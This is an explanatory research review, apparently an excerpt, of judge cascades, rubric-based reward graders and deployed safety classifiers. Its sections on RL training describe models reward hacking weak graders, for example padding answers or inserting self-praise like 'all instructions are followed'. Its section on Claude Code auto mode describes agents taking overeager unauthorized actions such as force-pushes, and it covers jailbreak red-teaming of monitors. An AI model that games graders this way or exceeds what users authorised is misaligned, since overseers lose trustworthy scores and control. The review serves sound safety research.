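These results conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch's less than they seem to, because GPT-6 Astra was not the most accurate judge in the study. The most accurate single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.1% on a pool of 4,850 items, and a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 91.2%. Here too, GPT-6 Astra shared Jev's most confident errors. On the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 100%, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two.

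The stronger judge helped on the items Jev was unsure about. Many of these required working something out, such as whether a program runs correctly, and a model that reasons at length can do that better. More reasoning is less likely to help when the right label depends on a convention the rubric leaves out.

### Different errors, same purpose

A second stage can improve a cascade's accuracy only if it differs from the first. The difference is useful when the judges try to apply the same criterion but differ in ability or evidence, and harmful when they apply different criteria, which is criterion drift. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from a log of disagreements.

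Suppose a first judge escalates 100 answers and the second reverses its verdict on 30. If both judges check factual accuracy, the reversals might be 25 corrections and 5 new errors, a net gain of 20. But if the second judge also requires a citation, it might reject 30 accurate answers only because they lack one. These reversals count as 30 new errors if the labels measure accuracy, but as 30 corrections if the labels follow the second judge's rubric. The operator therefore has to decide what the cascade is for before counting corrections and errors.

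Adding more models makes it hard to obtain useful differences between judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

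The results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that it is better to keep the same target and give the later judge something the earlier one lacks, such as more time to reason, the full conversation, or a way to run the code it is grading. Giving the later judge a different rubric would make the two judges disagree more, but the extra disagreement would be criterion drift.

### What a guarantee of agreement covers

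The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is for agreement with the human labels used for calibration. The same labels calibrate every judge in the cascade, which gives some protection against drift. If a cheap judge's criterion differs from the labellers', its confident verdicts will often disagree with the labels, so the procedure will raise that judge's confidence threshold and escalate more cases. The drift then increases the cost or reduces coverage, but agreement stays at the target.

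This protection depends on labels that follow the right standard. Suppose a health platform wants to remove dangerous advice, but its first judge checks for false statements and only its second checks for dangerous advice. If the calibration labels come from reviewers who removed only false statements, the first judge will match them and get a lenient threshold. The second will seem to make an error whenever it flags advice that is dangerous but not false, so it will get a very strict threshold or give no verdicts at all. The guarantee will still be valid, but the procedure will make little or no use of the judge with the right criterion.

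The loss depends on how often the two rubrics conflict. If they require opposite verdicts on 15% of the posts the cascade judges, and the cascade agrees with one rubric on 90% of all the posts, it could agree with the other on as few as 75%.

The guarantee also applies to average agreement over everything the cascade judges. If 2% of posts are personal stories that end in dangerous advice, the cascade could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 90% agreement. When violations are rare, agreement can be high even if recall is low, so a moderation team would need a separate guarantee for recall, calibrated on enough known violations.

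Finally, new items and their labels have to resemble the calibration data. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. That test changed which chatbots wrote the answers but not the labelling standard, so it does not show that the guarantee would hold under a new policy.

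The mix of items can affect a cascade's accuracy even under a constant standard. One simulation in *JEV-as-a-Judge* used 96 pairs, only 32 from the difficult set, to choose a threshold for escalation to GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the cascade did slightly better on the easier pairs but lost 4.8 points on the difficult ones. Unlike *Trust or Escalate*, this simulation used observed accuracy without a safety margin. The researchers later found that adding a margin and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task made such losses rare.

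### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the mismatch between the rubrics of two language model stages and measures the cascade's final verdicts. Estimates of the harm therefore rest on arithmetic and on tests of single judges.

The nearest evidence comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), in which three Claude models of different sizes graded the same reports with several versions of a checklist. With one original checklist, the models passed 97–100% of the correct reports. After four rounds of unchecked revision, all three passed only 5.6%. In a wider comparison of six checklist versions, changing the model altered at most 1.4% of verdicts. The checklist therefore determined the standard almost completely, at least for this kind of detailed rubric. The study did not test a cascade, but if a first stage used the revised checklist and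 rejected every report that failed it, at most 5.6% of the correct reports could pass, however good the second judge was.

Outside language model judging, Gu and Sheng's advertising experiment changed only one criterion, the bids. When the first stage used the same bids as the second, it kept far more of the right ads.

A direct test could use the same language model at both stages and try all four combinations of two rubrics, A and B. People would label every item under rubric B, including items that the first stage cleared. Comparing the cascade that used B at both stages with the one that used A first and B second would then show how much a mismatched first stage worsens the results, since the model, items and labels would be the same.

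## Training experiments with stacked reward signals

The experiments so far used fixed answers, but in training each round of rewards shifts the model's next answers towards what the judge scored highly. A difference between the judge's standard and the developer's therefore affects what the model writes as well as how it is scored.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the average is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.7 becomes more likely, whether the extra 0.2 came from being correct or from using a phrase that raises the grader's score.

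Developers stack graders in several ways. One score can act as a gate that overrides another. A single grader can also check an answer against many criteria and add up the verdicts. Finally, a cheaper judge, the training grader, can supply the rewards while a stronger judge, the reference grader, checks the trained model's answers without influencing the training. Even if the reference grader examines every answer it receives, the training grader has already influenced those answers.

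### A safety gate in front of a helpfulness score

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that year, documents an early gate of this kind. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The reward for an answer was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15;
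- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour.

At the threshold of 0.15, the safety model had a precision of 89% and a recall of 55% on Meta's safety test set. Suppose the chat model writes 1,000 unsafe answers to untagged prompts. At that recall, the gate catches 550 of them, and their low safety scores become their rewards. The other 450 are rewarded on their helpfulness scores alone. If the mix of answers resembles the test set, the gate also catches about 68 safe answers, since 550 is 89% of 618.

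Tagging reduces the number of unsafe answers that reach the helpfulness score. If 800 of the 1,000 unsafe answers were responses to tagged prompts, only the other 200 would depend on the threshold, and 90 of those would still reach the helpfulness score. However, the safety model may have lower recall on untagged prompts than on a safety test set, because the dangers in untagged prompts are probably less obvious.

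The formula also creates a jump at the threshold. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 has a reward of 0.14 before rescaling. If a small change of wording lifts the safety score to 0.16, the reward becomes 0.9. Training therefore favours any wording that lifts a helpful but unsafe answer just above the threshold, and making the answer safer beyond that point adds no reward.

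Meta used another reward model, trained on a broad range of public data, to check whether its rewards had diverged from human preferences. It found no sign that they had, and suggested that regular updates might have helped. Meta also compared its chat models with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. Llama 2 still won, but by a smaller margin than under Meta's own reward models. These checks covered the whole training process, so they do not show how much harm the gate's missed answers did.

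### A weak training grader and a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of a mismatched grader more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they trained models on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the intended task.

The reward is the usual weighted rubric score, extended to criteria that describe faults and have negative weights. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 when the training grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, then

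R = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / Σ |wₖ|.

An answer that meets a criterion of weight 5, misses one of weight 3, and avoids a fault of weight −2 gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. All the weights in the study's data were positive, so the second sum was always zero.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions but did not influence training. Any gap between the grader and the panel therefore came from how the models applied the rubrics.

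Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to the same 300 test prompts. They identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected is what they call the exploitation rate. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel members reject does not count as exploitation, which keeps the estimate conservative.

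| Training grader | Subject | Verdicts wrongly crediting a criterion, before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria, but the starting rate was 39% because the original model met only about a quarter of the criteria by the panel's standard. Out of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have correctly credited about 18 and wrongly credited about 10, so over a third of its credits were wrong before training began. The rise to 65% is better evidence of exploitation than the starting rate.

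When the model was trained with the weak grader in medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training grader's reward kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

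As an outside check, the models were scored on the medical benchmark HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The study describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, though its listed scores imply about a fifth. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

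The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by telling a patient to call a doctor but not to stop taking a drug. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, such as a reason it never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

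In all three types, the grader applied a looser criterion than the written one. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, but the three types made up nearly the same proportions of each grader's errors, and these proportions barely changed during training. GPT-5.4 classified the cases and was also part of the panel, so the classification is not fully independent of the panel's verdicts.

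The panel is also an imperfect standard. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79–81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been right. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This strengthens the case against the weak grader, as does a decline on HealthBench, at least in medicine. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages could differ in a repeat.

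### Judges with the rubric and judges without it

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which a better grader did not solve. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they worked without the rubric.

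The judges without the rubric scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall score fell by 1.02. The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight, 22.5%, on avoiding faults, and the overall score on its questions fell by only 0.24 points. These are correlations, since the researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

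The instructions for the judges "without the rubric" still listed qualities to score and emphasized factual errors. The reversal therefore reflects a difference between two standards, one that mostly counts what an answer includes and one that also penalizes padding and mistakes. If the developer wanted the second standard, the training stage used the wrong criterion.

### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

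*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the reversal. When a reward adds up separate criteria, easy points can make up for a serious omission. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but omits the tenth, an instruction to call an ambulance. Its reward is 0.9. If the reward instead gives credit for that instruction and three related criteria only when the answer meets all four, the same answer earns 0.6.

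The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a summed medical checklist. The model's coverage, which is its HealthBench score under the criteria written for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training did not use, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

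Next, they kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the criteria combined, giving credit for a group only if all its criteria held. Appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the 28-point loss, and coverage was slightly higher, at 33.8. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8. Having the judge read the unchanged checklist and give one overall score did about as well, at 36.7.

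Other changes helped much less. Making the answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, and reweighting the criteria left it at 25.3. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it almost stopped the model from learning.

A test on the original model's answers showed the problem before any training. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Under the summed checklist, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, mention one extra item and still receive a higher reward. Under the grouped checklist, naming an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward. Developers could run such a test with little effort on any reward they plan to use.

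The explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is compatible with the Scale AI group's view that gaps in the rubrics were to blame, although the paper presents these results as a challenge to that view. Regrouping left two-thirds of the loss in place, and even the model trained with ProRubric ended 17 points below the original model on appropriateness. Its answers were still about three times as long as the original model's, because extra material could earn credit from another group of criteria. In science, regrouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them with ProRubric's method recovered 7.5.

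Two stages of a cascade can therefore use the same criteria and agree on every individual verdict, yet apply different standards because they combine the verdicts differently.

Developers can also add criteria for the faults they find. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving a high reward. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One required the answer to be free of odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence. When they removed these criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers came back. They base this finding on reading the answers and give no counts.

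They also trained the grader on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people (measured by F1) from 0.515 to 0.728. They rewarded an answer only if it met every criterion, including the two new ones, so meeting the other criteria could not make up for self-praise.

Training with this all-or-nothing reward raised the model's score on the group's benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1. Training with a reward equal to the share of criteria met raised it to 53.6. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward had the advantage of matching the final test. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, however, the model scored higher with the fractional reward (64.4) than with the all-or-nothing reward (56.4).

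### Why training widens a small mismatch

A filter applied to a fixed set of answers makes a limited number of mistakes. Suppose 1% of answers contain self-praise, and the grader scores them higher than they deserve. A filter might let all of them through, but they would still be only 1% of the original set. In training, the extra reward makes self-praise more common, so the next batch contains more of it to reward.

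If each round of training raised the odds of self-praise by 10%, its share would grow from 1% to 54% after 50 rounds and to over 99% after 100. If each round raised the odds by only 5%, the share would still reach 57% after 100 rounds, so a smaller mismatch would slow the process but not stop it. Real training is less regular because other rewards and the KL penalty can counteract self-praise.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to isolating this effect. They added a bonus of 0.5 to one judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Because they still had the original score, they could see exactly when the combined score diverged from it.

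Qwen3-4B was trained with each bonus on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The training score then climbed while the original judge's score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two combinations, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature the bonus rewarded.

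A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistake only if its own answers sometimes trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, it began with the kind that had the highest product, but in only 6 was this the kind the judge accepted most often. In three runs with each of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate judge every time and the less accurate one only once. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation in training.

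The same experiments found exploitation only on hard questions. GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of the group's scores. When the grader accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets about seven times the boost that each accepted answer gets when seven pass. On a hard question, the only accepted answer may well be an exploit, and it would get this larger boost.

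Random errors are less dangerous than systematic ones, because no particular behaviour reliably earns a reward from them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or ruin the model. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In a study of arithmetic, the grader wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that the overall error rate is not enough to predict the outcome when errors are systematic.

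The distinction between execution errors and criterion drift matters in training. Scattered execution errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a grader with a different criterion errs in the same direction every time, so the model can learn what that criterion rewards. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that large amounts of random error can also lower final accuracy, and that systematic errors tied to particular questions do limited damage if the model cannot trigger them itself.

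A grader that is too strict can also distort what a model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A filter with the same fault would have discarded the English answers without changing the language of later ones.

### Checking against a stronger judge during training

If a developer uses the reference grader only after training, the model may already have passed its best point, but running that grader on every answer would usually cost too much. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked the model every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much.

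For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, scores from the training judge and the reference judge both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and began to fall, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A gap alone would not show that the model was exploiting its grader. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were simply stricter and always scored answers 29 points lower, the two curves would stay parallel. They diverge only when the answers change in a way that the two judges score differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might change along with the answers, but the trained model's increasingly uniform, template-like writing suggests that it had learned shortcuts.

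Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning signal that needs no reference judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. As the model learned to follow the rubric, this difference shrank. Under the weak graders, it stopped shrinking or grew again at about the time the panel's reward peaked. The two turning points were within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs. But the signal measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it would probably not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

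Yang and colleagues also tried to make the training grader harder to exploit. Their method leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the reference score late in training averaged 57.4% on science and 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% under the full rubric. This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

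Benchmark tests of the judge do not replace these checks. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits that preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark can still shift its preferences elsewhere, along with the behaviour of a model trained on those preferences. If nobody notices such a shift before release, the developer may have to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

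The choice of reference judge can also decide whether a trained model passes the final check before release. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from the original model and the one trained on a summed checklist, without a rubric. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%.

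## What deployed systems report

Few companies that run cascades on live traffic publish error rates for each stage. The most informative figures come from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions in place of the user.

### One prompt with two endings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier with two stages. Both use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompt, except for its final instruction. In the first stage, that instruction is to err on the side of blocking and to answer yes or no without reasoning. The second stage runs only on actions that the first flags, and its instruction is to reason carefully. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

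| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The 52 real cases are "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user had allowed while trying to solve the user's problem. The synthetic cases are attempts to send private data to outsiders.

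The second stage released about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, since (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5 ≈ 0.95. It also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, about 11% of them in the real cases, where recall fell from 93.4% to 83%, and about 4% in the synthetic cases.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions that reach the classifier were dangerous, the second stage would release about 809 harmless actions and one dangerous one. The share of blocked actions that are dangerous would rise from about 1% to 17%.

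Auto mode could hardly work without the second stage. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If a session reaches 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. A session of 200 harmless actions would have about 17 wrong blocks with the first stage alone, close to the limit of 20, compared with about one with both stages.

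The miss rates are much less certain than the false-positive rates. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 cases, so that stage may miss a larger share of new ones.

The cases may also be easier than average to recognize. They come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see, and Anthropic warns that people who approve so many stop paying close attention.

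### Consent that did not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's recorded history with a force-push, which the request did not mention. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one.

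Under the prompt's rule for such cases, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so the misses are execution errors. But they all go in the same direction, as if a related request were permission enough. Similarly, the training grader GPT-4o-mini gave credit for points that an answer only implied. If the classifier regularly errs this way, the criterion it applies is looser than its rubric, and running it again will not help. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct the problem but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

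It is not clear which difference between the stages causes the extra misses. An instruction to err toward blocking should raise both true catches and false alarms, even if the model understands the action no better. Reasoning could help the model recognize false alarms, but it could also give the model more chances to find something that looks like consent. Anthropic changed both the instruction and the use of reasoning between stages. To separate their effects, it would also have to test the first-stage instruction with reasoning and the second-stage instruction without it, and run all four combinations on the same actions.

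Misread consent should be rarer in the synthetic cases, because a user's request seldom resembles permission to send private data to a stranger. The second stage did release a smaller share of the true catches there (4%, compared with 11% in the real cases), but with only 52 real cases, much of that difference could be due to chance.

### What "the user" means

A stage's criterion also depends on the input it receives. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

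Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the explanations and results made it worse on the overeager cases. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Without the user's messages, it could judge whether a command looked dangerous but not whether the user had authorized it.

A classifier's criterion can change meaning when one agent delegates to another. Claude Code's main agent can give part of a task to a subagent, which works under the same classifier. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the rubric's references to what the user authorized now apply to what the main agent requested. Suppose a user asks why a nightly job keeps failing, and the main agent instructs a subagent to delete the job and create a new one. The subagent's classifier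 receives a request for deletion followed by a deletion, so the action looks fully authorized, even though the user asked only for an explanation.

Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at delegation, when the classifier can still compare it with what the person wrote, and can block the handoff. Before the results return to the main agent, a second check reviews everything the subagent did, but this check can only add a warning. Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for the two checks, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

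Many actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. These rules depend on the type of action, not on whether the user wanted it, so they allow unwanted edits inside the project on the assumption that the harm is reversible.

### Resemblance first, policy second

The two stages of TikTok's moderation cascade apply explicitly different tests. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, a "router" that compares each new video with a bank of "seed" videos representing known kinds of harmful content. The router converts videos into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the videos are similar. It sends videos that are close enough to a seed to the second stage and filters out the other 97.5% of traffic. The second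 stage, a language model that can also process images, answers yes or no to whether the video breaks a particular policy.

Resemblance is a practical test for a first stage because the router needs no labelled training data and moderators can respond to a new trend by adding seeds. However, a harmful video that resembles none of the seeds never reaches the language model, even if the model would have recognized it, and is missed unless another of TikTok's systems catches it. Wang and colleagues wanted a language model because older classifiers often fail on implicit violations, such as subtle misinformation. A search for similar videos may also be least likely to find these violations.

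The test set could not reveal violations in videos the router had discarded, because its 50,000 videos were drawn at random from those the router had passed. Trained annotators labeled them. The examples used to train the language model to moderate came from the same part of the traffic. On this test set, the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, rose from 36.8 with an older type of classifier to 61.3 with the language model, the 66.5% improvement that Wang and colleagues report. Recall here is the share of violations caught among videos that had passed the router. If the platform received 100 million videos a day and one in a thousand of the discarded ones broke a rule, the cascade would miss 97,500 violations a day without any effect on the score.

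TikTok's live experiment is better evidence. It compared the cascade with the existing system on 12 kinds of violation. The number of automatic moderation actions rose by 41% on average (22% to 66% for individual kinds), and precision improved by 19%. If both figures have the same baseline, the cascade took at least 68% more *correct* actions, since 1.41 × 1.19 ≈ 1.68. The two arms of such an experiment should contain about the same share of violations, so recall must have risen by a similar proportion. But the experiment can't show the level of recall, which could have risen from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%.

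Wang and colleagues put the cost at 1.5% of running the language model on every video. This is surprisingly low, since the model still examines 2.5% of videos. They acknowledge that the system may miss violations because of the router's limitations, but they don't estimate this risk.

### A second stage that keeps the first one's score

In auto mode, the second stage can overrule the first completely. Anthropic chose a different arrangement for the classifiers that stop its chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system in which a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose. The final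 score combines both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are logits, so a positive score means that a stage's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−3) = 0.85, and the system refuses even though the classifier's score indicates that the conversation is harmless. If the probe had given only 1, the final score would be −0.8 and the conversation would continue. The classifier can therefore overrule a slightly positive probe score, but it needs a very negative score of its own to overrule a high one. In auto mode, the classifier would have cleared the conversation in both cases.

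Keeping the first score makes sense if it contains information that the second stage lacks. On about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the gain, so it may be somewhat overstated, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

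The design also limits criterion drift. The probe was trained on the same kind of conversations as the separate classifiers, and its labels came from a classifier trained on the same written rules, so the two stages have the same target even though they use different evidence. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and because it has a weight of 0.55 in the final score, that tendency carries over.

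Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score was high enough for a refusal in 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The other 94.5% of traffic depended on the probe alone, so combining the scores could not catch anything the probe had scored too low.

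Anthropic measured how well the system resists attack by paying people to try to break it and counting the high-risk attacks they found. An attack was high-risk if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
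| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in cost is well established, but the ranking by robustness is not. If the final system were as easy to break as the cascade of two classifiers, we would expect 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and the testers would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were only as strong as the previous generation, there would be about a 12% chance of a result this good. The count also depends on who does the testing. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the two-classifier cascade that worked across many questions, while the paid testers had found none.

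Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original version of the classifiers. In their own comparison, however, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction from that generation was about a third. These rates are shares of all traffic, including any requests that deserved refusal, so they are not false-positive rates.

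### A probe that can settle a case either way

Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests uses a probe to decide most cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. It performed best when about 8% of cases went to the language model.

The language model is not simply a better judge. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe and two versions of Gemini on several kinds of prompt:

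| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks written by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmless lookalikes flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |

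The probe missed fewer attacks than Flash in long prompts and among known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), but it missed more when an attack developed over several turns. This helps explain why sending more cases to the language model eventually raised the overall error. Beyond a certain point, the extra cases were ones the probe already handled well.

Flash and Pro received the same prompt, but Pro missed almost twice as many short attacks and flagged about half as many harmless lookalikes, which suggests that it required stronger evidence before calling something an attack. An engineer who replaced Flash with Pro, the larger model, would make the second stage stricter about what counts as an attack without changing the prompt. Under the researchers' weighting of errors, Flash was the better second stage at every level of cost. The researchers also tried eight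 other prompts and found no significant improvement.

The probe learned its standard from examples, many of them labelled by cybersecurity experts. The second-stage language model followed a written prompt, so changing the prompt would change only that stage's standard. Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but these error rates come from test sets, which contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does.

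### Topic first, threat second

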